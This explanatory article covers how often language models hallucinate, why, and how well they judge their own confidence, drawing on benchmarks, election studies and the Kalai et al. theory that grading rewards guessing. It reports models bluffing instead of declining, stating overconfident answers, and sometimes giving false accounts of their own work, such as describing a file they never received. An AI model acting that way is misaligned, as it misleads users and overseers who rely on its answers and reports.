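The best net score more than tripled in ten months. Google made its gains mainly by reducing wrong answers. Argon gives slightly fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro, but about 33 fewer wrong ones. Anthropic's gains came mainly from knowledge. Fable 5.1 gives 12 more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and only about two more wrong ones. Both changes are progress, because neither company merely replaced right answers with refusals.

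Hallucination rates can rise from one model to the next, as they did from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the rate also rose for Opus 5, by 14 points to 50%. Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain, but still scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 overall.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, at 26% to 28%, well below the rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.1 a year later. But Haiku can't have answered more than about a quarter of the questions correctly, or it would also have had the highest net score. A developer can lower the hallucination rate by making a model decline to answer more often, so the rate measures progress only when accuracy holds steady or improves.

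These percentages apply to questions that Artificial Analysis chose for their difficulty. The 22% error rate does not apply to easy questions, such as what the capital of France is. The best model also depends on the subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and science.

### Why other tests rank models differently

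SimpleQA Verified also tests recall. Researchers at Google took 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, removing duplicates and correcting wrong answers in the key, and published the result as *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). Their main score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. If a model gets *R* questions right and *W* wrong out of 100, its score is:

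*F* = 2*R* / (100 + *R* + *W*)

With the AA-Omniscience figures above, this formula would give Fable 5.1 about 72% and Argon 64%, even though their net scores are equal. A wrong answer lowers *F* only slightly more than a refusal does, so a model that guesses freely does better on SimpleQA Verified than on AA-Omniscience, even if the questions are equally hard.

Other tests supply the facts and check whether the model sticks to them. Vectara, a company that sells search software, asks models to summarize a document using only the information in it. A program then looks for claims that the document doesn't support. Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of summaries with at least one such claim, so it measures something quite different from AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. A model that recalls few facts can do very well on Vectara's test, because the document contains everything it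 needs.

Vectara's measure also favours short summaries. If each claim has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 10 claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims has a 14% chance. A model that writes the longer summaries would therefore get almost three times the hallucination rate of one that writes the shorter ones, even though both make mistakes at the same rate per claim.

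Google DeepMind's FACTS suite (2025) averages scores from four tests, which cover recall, answers found through web search, questions about images, and long answers based on a supplied document. In the last test, called Grounding, the grader also checks whether the response meets the user's request, so a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. The average is a reasonable guide to overall factual ability, but it can hide a serious weakness in one of the four areas.

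Gemini 3 Pro's results on these tests varied widely in late 2025. It led AA-Omniscience on net score and accuracy, scored 72% on SimpleQA Verified, and came first on FACTS with about 69%. But its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 88%, and on Vectara's board more than a tenth of its summaries contained unsupported claims, compared with about 3% for Google's much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All of these results can be right, because Gemini 3 Pro could recall a great deal but rarely declined to answer, and was not especially accurate when summarizing a document it was given.

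Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a similar split. The hallucination rate fell by 38 points, and the model took first place on Artificial Analysis' overall index. But *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that it did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 in The Decoder's own fact-checking test. It verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than even Gemini 3 Pro.

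### Questions about the news

People mostly use chatbots with web search and ask about things that matter to them that day. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, studied this kind of use in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, then assessed about 3,000 answers.

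They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes faults other than falsehood, though many reports treated it as an error rate. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. ChatGPT, for example, still named Francis as the current pope after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

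About six months earlier, the BBC had found significant problems in 51% of answers in a smaller test. That test covered only the BBC's own journalism, so comparing the two figures gives weak evidence of improvement. Both tests also predate every model in the tables above. The 20% figure is a reasonable estimate for mid-2025, but the companies have since replaced the models behind all four chatbots.

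### Questions about voting

Newer evidence comes from the US midterms of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on an ongoing study for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy. The researchers put real voters' questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

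In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline. Across all the questions, including those about candidates and policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim.

Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If the researchers asked all seven products the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. When one user asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, it gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, so anyone who relied on them could have lost the chance to vote.

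Claude's result is surprising given Anthropic's lead in factual recall. One likely explanation is that election rules differ between states and change from year to year, so a chatbot has to look up the current ones. A model that answers readily from memory may give last year's date. Anthropic instead said that part of the study used its interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

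A 5.9% rate of potentially harmful answers is about 1.2 nines of reliability, while trained people reach two to three nines on single, familiar steps. The fairest comparison would be with the clerks who answer the phone at election offices, because a voter without a chatbot might well call them.

In another study from the same campaign, Forum AI, a startup that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of eight chatbots' answers about the election, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, which summarises a Japan Times article. That is about eight times the 5.1% in the study NPR reported. The two groups asked different questions and probably set different thresholds for what counts as an error. An evaluator who counts every mistake, however small, will fail many long answers that an evaluator looking only for clear errors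 would pass.

Some of Forum AI's examples were serious. Claude described a North Carolina congressman, Don Davis, as a former school superintendent, confusing him with someone else. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to apply for a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. The evaluators also found hundreds of cases in which chatbots attributed words to candidates, officials or observers who had never said them. Web search reduces such inventions but does not eliminate them, as researchers also found with HalluHard, a test of long conversations.

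Chatbots with web search can also repeat other people's falsehoods. In late October, a video probably altered with AI made a baseless accusation against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews repeated the accusation as fact. Microsoft said that little reliable information was available at the time. Once fact-checkers had debunked the video, the same products referred users to the corrections. The Brennan Center for Justice found that leading chatbots rejected long-running conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines, even when users kept insisting. Good sources on those theories were plentiful.

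## Why do language models make things up, and can it be prevented?

Language models make things up for two main reasons. Pretraining teaches them to imitate text, and writers state facts far more often than they admit ignorance. Developers then judge the models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that declines to answer. Developers can prevent many of these errors by training a model to decline when it is unsure, but it will also withhold some correct answers.

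### Writing is harder than judging

Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech give the most developed account of the causes in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

They begin with pretraining, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Real text contains plenty, so real models should do worse than the result implies. Even with perfect text, they prove, a model that imitates it well will state falsehoods about some subjects. The proof compares writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones:

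1. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*.
2. Make up a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random errors.
3. Use the language model to label each item. The model gives every statement a probability, so label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise.
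4. Compare the share of items that this method mislabels with the share of errors in the text that the model writes.

The result is a minimum error rate for the model's own writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The term |*V*|/|*E*|, the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, is tiny for most kinds of fact. The last term, *δ*, roughly measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

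The factor of two arises because random errors make up only half the test. If the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, it writes that statement more than twice as often as the statement appears in the test. The model can also err by giving some true statements a probability below this threshold. A calibrated model puts about as much of its total probability below the threshold as the training text does. True statements there can account for only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

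Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. If a model gave too much probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and the training algorithm is designed to make that kind of improvement.

For example, suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people never appeared in the training text. There are 1,000 true statements of the form "this person was born on this date" and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned the form of these statements but nothing that makes one date more likely than another, so it gives each of the 365,000 statements the same probability, 1/365,000. That is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the method labels every statement invalid and mislabels all the true ones, which are half of the test. Here *δ* is zero, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1,000/364,000, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate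 is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

Unlike birthdays, spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words. The model therefore mislabels few spellings, and its minimum error rate is close to zero. This is why a model can invent a birthday and still spell the month correctly.

### Facts that appear only once

Researchers can estimate how many facts are missing from a training set, even though nobody can list them, using a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%.

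Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from any rule. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are about people whose birthday appears exactly once. About 20% of any further mentions would then be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text. A model that imitates the text will supply birthdays for those people too, and nearly all will be wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, which are used only to estimate how many are missing.

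The exact minimum, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a billion examples, an *s* of 20% gives a minimum error rate of about 19%. With a million examples, the correction is much larger and the minimum falls below 8%. The researchers also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above *s*, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum from the same assumptions.

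Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem holds however many of them the text contains. A model that imitates these replies learns how often writers lacked a fact, but the facts writers lack are different from the ones the model can't reliably produce. An obituary writer knows when the person was born and gives the date, so a model that imitates obituaries also gives a date, even when it can't produce the right one.

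Kalai and colleagues say that experiments by Miao and Kearns, published in 2026, largely support the predicted link between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once in training.

### Errors that have other causes

The theory also predicts which facts a model should get right. Most country capitals appear many times in the training text, so *s* is zero and there is no minimum error rate. As predicted, models rarely get capitals wrong.

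Invented references are harder to explain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that academics publicise their papers, so a typical title appears on a personal page, in a CV and in several indexes. Models therefore have no statistical reason to make up titles, yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Lawyers have paid a $5,000 fine for submitting court cases that a chatbot invented. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else. If so, looking titles up in a database would help, even if the database were built only from the training text.

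Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Better models can eliminate this kind of error, but they can't work out a birthday that nobody recorded.

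Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for models to misreport a document that the user has supplied, because a program could check the answer against the document and discard anything unsupported. Models still do it, so the theory accounts for only some of the false statements that users see.

### How grading rewards guessing

These minimums apply to base models. In post-training, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive this stage because of how the industry grades its models.

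Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores 0.6 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. For the model that is 60% confident, a guess now has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to decline. In general, a guess has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*.

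| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess at 60% confidence | Guess at 80% | Guess at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering entrance exam has them, the American SAT once did, and the net score in AA-Omniscience is the 50% case. The researchers add that the question itself should state the penalty. Otherwise the model has to guess how cautious to be, and a model that suits a lenient test will do badly on a strict one. They also want the best-known tests to adopt such penalties, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when dozens of others reward guessing.

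"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten influential tests, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, rates conversations on a ten-point scale. Under its scoring instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while an answer that contains hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

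### An experiment with four models

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested how grading affects the appeal of a simple fix, in which a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. This table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

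| | Right, no fix | Wrong, no fix | Right, with fix | Wrong, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The fix cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two-thirds but lowered its accuracy by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. With no penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

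Telling the models about the penalty did not make them cautious enough. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the fix, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Changing the scoring gives developers a reason to train for caution, but the model still needs a way to recognise which of its answers are doubtful.

The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores can make a useful fix look bad. It is harder to establish whether those scores explain why companies release models that guess. Kalai and colleagues note that companies advertise results on these tests, which suggests they might. But AA-Omniscience has penalised wrong answers since November 2025, and since then Google's models have come to decline to answer far more often, while the hallucination rates of some new Anthropic models have risen. Axios'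 *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) offers another explanation, that AI companies could do more about hallucination but put speed and scale first.

### Theorems about calibrated models

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to take the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, as such a claim. Their result, a forerunner of the birthday theorem, applies to models generating text without a prompt. In their example, sentences describe who ate what for lunch, and where. If half of the lunches in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

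The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is true, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than any other. In the simplest case, the minimum error rate is the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, minus the model's miscalibration, minus 7/√*n* (where *n* is the number of training documents), minus 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. That ratio is tiny for lunches, but it is 1/364 for birthdays, so the last term subtracts about 82 percentage points and usually leaves no minimum. The 2025 theorem reduced this deduction to about half a percentage point.

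*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often it must. It also points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's result, with weaker assumptions, gives no minimum hallucination rate once the training set is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements.

A model can avoid this limit by giving up calibration in this particular sense. If it declines to name unknown birthdays, it no longer writes like its training text, so *δ* is large and the formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai and Vempala note that post-training already does something like this, reducing both hallucination and calibration.

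### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader argument that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every possible model down the side of a table and every possible question along the top, and fill in each model's answers. They then define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer on the diagonal, shown in bold here.

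| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

Model A is wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3. Every model gets at least one question wrong, however long the list is. Xu and colleagues make every model wrong infinitely often by choosing, for each question, a correct answer that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list.

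The mathematics is sound, but the proof works by choosing the "correct" answers after the models have given theirs, so those answers need not relate to any question a person would ask. In an email quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, Xu and colleagues wrote that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". That claim goes further than the proof, which shows only that there is some computable rule the model gets wrong.

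The theorem also covers anything whose answers a computer could reproduce, including a pocket calculator. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the theorem covers people too. It therefore can't explain why a model would be less reliable than a person.

It also doesn't give an error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which every model gets infinitely many questions wrong when judged against the same set of correct answers. As the title suggests, hallucinations could still be extremely rare. A model might be wrong on every question longer than a million words, which is infinitely many questions, and nobody would notice. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from a similar proof that hallucination is pervasive, but a proof about infinitely many inputs doesn't establish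 that.

The two sides differ most over how to treat a refusal to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It does sums, looks up a fixed list of questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues' formal definition would count those refusals as hallucinations because they are not the correct answer. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) likewise treats silence or refusal as failing the task. A refusal may be unhelpful, but it is not a hallucination in the ordinary sense of the word.

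Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, but add that if it answers even one question outside its training data, it will be wrong in "some formal world". For the simple program, that could be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11. They also accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult databases or other outside sources.

A more practical part of their paper concerns problems that would take any realistic computer too long to solve. For example, listing every string of 100 letters from a two-letter alphabet would mean writing out 2¹⁰⁰ strings, so a model that claims to have done it is wrong. But the model could truthfully reply that the list is too long, just as it could admit that it can't decrypt a message.

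### Built in, or avoidable?

Some critics object to how language models work. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, stresses that developers build them to predict the next word. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up* draws on her point to argue that making things up is part of the model. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* quotes Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who similarly write that the models are "not designed to represent the world at all".

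OpenAI's own researchers have given this view some of its best support. Their theorem shows that learning to predict text produces falsehoods even when every sentence in the text is true. Computerworld, as quoted by FlowingData, reported that the research identified three factors that make hallucinations inevitable: rare facts, models too limited for the task, and problems too hard to compute. Each factor can keep a model from finding the right answer, but none prevents it from responding that it doesn't know.

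OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion, that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It adds that recognizing uncertainty can take less ability than answering correctly. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

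The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that OpenAI needs to believe that hallucination can be solved without unpredictable breakthroughs. That is a good reason to be wary of the company's optimism, though anyone can check its proofs. A bigger weakness in its argument is that the simple program with a list of answers shows only that some system can avoid hallucination, not that one can do so and still be useful for the huge range of questions people ask chatbots.

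### What Gemini 4 shows about the cost

Google's recent models are the best test of the two positions. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% to 15% with little loss of accuracy. The Decoder reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also at 88%, so Gemini 3 Pro had not improved on their rate.

The rate of bluffing fell this far even though the models still began with pretraining, which is strong evidence that next-word prediction doesn't force a language model to bluff when it lacks an answer. But Argon still gives some wrong answers, and it fails to give a full answer to half of the questions.

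The drawback of letting a model abstain is that it withholds some answers it would have gotten right. To count them, a tester has to ask the same questions again and tell the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

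By declining to answer some questions, GPT-5-mini lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. Almost any user would be better off avoiding nearly ten errors for each right answer lost. The older o4-mini, which rarely declined, got 20.6% of the same questions right and 76.8% wrong. It looked more accurate than GPT-5-mini only because GPT-5-mini declined some questions it would have answered correctly.

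Withholding uncertain answers becomes less worthwhile as a model learns more, because more of its guesses would be right. In the experiment with four models, the consistency check led Gemini 3 Pro to give 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it avoided about two wrong answers for each right one it lost. Argon's ratio is unknown without a similar test, but it might have correctly answered some of the questions it leaves unanswered.

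Abstaining is also easiest on short quiz questions. A biography may contain 30 claims, and a careful model has to leave out the doubtful ones while still writing something worth reading. Kalai and colleagues cite a related trade-off found by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025). For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

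The evidence favours OpenAI's view that developers can make hallucination rare for questions with short, definite answers. It gives less support to the stronger claim that they can make it rare in everything a chatbot writes. Bender's criticism holds for base models and explains why making a model cautious takes extra work, but it doesn't show that this work must fail.

### What the companies disclose

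The companies publish much more about how often their models abstain than about how they trained them to abstain. OpenAI reports that a small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini, but doesn't explain what produced the change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, of which about one covers model training. Most of the rest is about misuse and the risk of losing control of AI.

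The method matters because each would fail in different ways. Google could have penalised wrong answers during reinforcement learning, trained the model on examples of appropriate refusals, or added a check after the model drafts its answer. A model trained on refusals to quiz questions might reliably decline those but still invent details in a long report. A check like the one in the experiment would cover more kinds of answer but take about three model calls instead of one.

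Without the companies' help, outsiders can get some evidence of whether a model can judge its own chances of being right by asking it the same questions several times, with a different penalty for wrong answers each time. A model that can do this will answer nearly everything when there is no penalty and decline more questions as the penalty rises, mostly ones it would have answered wrongly. If it has only learned to refuse certain kinds of question, it will decline the same ones every time.

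## Can models tell when they are wrong?

Language models can tell when they are wrong only to a limited extent. They tend to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but the difference is often too small to identify the errors, and on hard questions their confidence is much too high. They also sometimes give false accounts of their own work, such as describing a file they never received.

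### Scoring a model's confidence

Researchers usually ask a model for an answer and the probability that it is right. Suppose three models give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, but state different confidence in them.

| Answer | Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | Right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | Right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
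| 4 | Right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | Right | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 7 | Wrong | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 8 | Wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 9 | Wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | Wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |

A tester finds the calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Model A has one group, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its error is zero. Model B's error is also zero, because it gets four out of five answers right at 80% confidence and two out of five right at 40%. Model C states 95% confidence on its six right answers, which is 5 points too low, and 85% on its four wrong ones, which is 85 points too high. Its error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 85, or 37 points.

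The Brier score is calculated from each answer separately. The tester counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the stated probability, squares the difference and averages the squares over all the answers. A lower score is better. For Model A, each right answer contributes (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and each wrong one contributes 0.6², or 0.36, for an average of 0.24.

Discrimination is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 24 pairs here, and counts the share in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Model B's right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so it scores (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Statisticians call this measure AUROC. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

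| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 points | 0 points | 37 points |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it states the same confidence for every answer, so its confidence doesn't show which four are wrong. Model C does worst on the first two measures, but anyone who noticed the pattern could throw out every answer below 90% confidence and keep only right ones. A developer can often correct poor calibration afterwards by testing the model on questions with known answers and adjusting the confidence it states. That adjustment can't separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones.

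### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote on subjects from Biblical Hebrew to hummingbird anatomy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised the exam and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). When the exam launched in 2025, the leading models got fewer than one question in ten right and were usually confident in their wrong answers.

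This table adds some later models, using results from May 2026 listed in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Right | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 89 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 84 | 96 |
| o1 | 8% | 83 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |

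Calibration error has fallen a lot, but partly because the models get more questions right. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, shown in the last column. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is within about 3 points of its share, so its stated confidence was hardly better calibrated than constant certainty, while GPT-5.4 Pro did clearly better.

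Newer results are also mixed, and they show that calibration doesn't depend on accuracy alone. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in November 2026, the most accurate model gets 54.8% right and has a calibration error of 39. The second most accurate gets 46.5% right and has an error of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy as the second model, but its calibration error is more than twice as high.

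The exam probably exaggerated models' overconfidence at launch. Its organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer, so the questions that remained were partly a collection of those models' confident mistakes. Even a model well calibrated on questions in general would look overconfident on a set chosen this way. The exam's calibration error is also calculated by squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. By that method, Model C's error would be 54 points instead of 37.

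### Too confident on hard questions, too modest on easy ones

On a wider range of questions, models are less overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

That average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. It would arise in any person or model whose confidence falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones.

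The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the type of question. It gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess the person's age at death. The model must also give the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which researchers can check against American life tables. On average, the models put the probability of being within one year at 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

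Models trained to reason before answering had an average calibration error of about 4 points on LifeEval, compared with 15 for the others. Many of the reasoning models were also newer or larger, so the averages don't prove that reasoning was the cause. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a closer comparison, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1, which reasons before answering, had an error of 3 points, while V3 had an error of 12.

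LifeEval suits this kind of reasoning because a model can work out roughly how widely lifespans vary, whereas it can't work out how far off a half-remembered date might be.

### Can confidence pick out the errors?

A model's stated confidence can reveal little about whether its answer is right. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, researchers asked models to rate their confidence in each of 237 answers on a nursing exam. GPT-4o gave high confidence, at least 8 out of 10, to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. A supervisor who checked only the lower-confidence answers would have looked at five and corrected four, raising accuracy from 70% to 72%.

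Models may have more information about their errors than they state. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' stated confidence with the probability they computed internally for their chosen answer. Stated confidence was above 80% whether the answer was right or wrong, but the internal probability was significantly more likely to be above 80% when the answer was right.

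A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that asking a model to answer as an expert or as a layman changed its stated confidence in line with stereotypes, while its accuracy stayed the same. A user who tells a chatbot to act as a leading surgeon may therefore get more confident answers that are no more likely to be correct.

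These three studies show that stated confidence can be nearly useless for finding errors, but they tested models that companies have since replaced. A hospital choosing a current model would have to measure how well that model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How people and models judge themselves after a test

Margondai and colleagues argue that human experts typically know the limits of their competence in a way that current models do not. Part of their evidence is the models' high calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam when it launched, but there was no human calibration error to compare it with.

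*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) directly compared chatbots with people, although the people were members of the public, not experts. In five studies, people and chatbots predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified sketches, and answered two sets of trivia questions. In the last three, they estimated their score before and after the test, without finding out how they had done. These are the average results for 20 sketches.

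| | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

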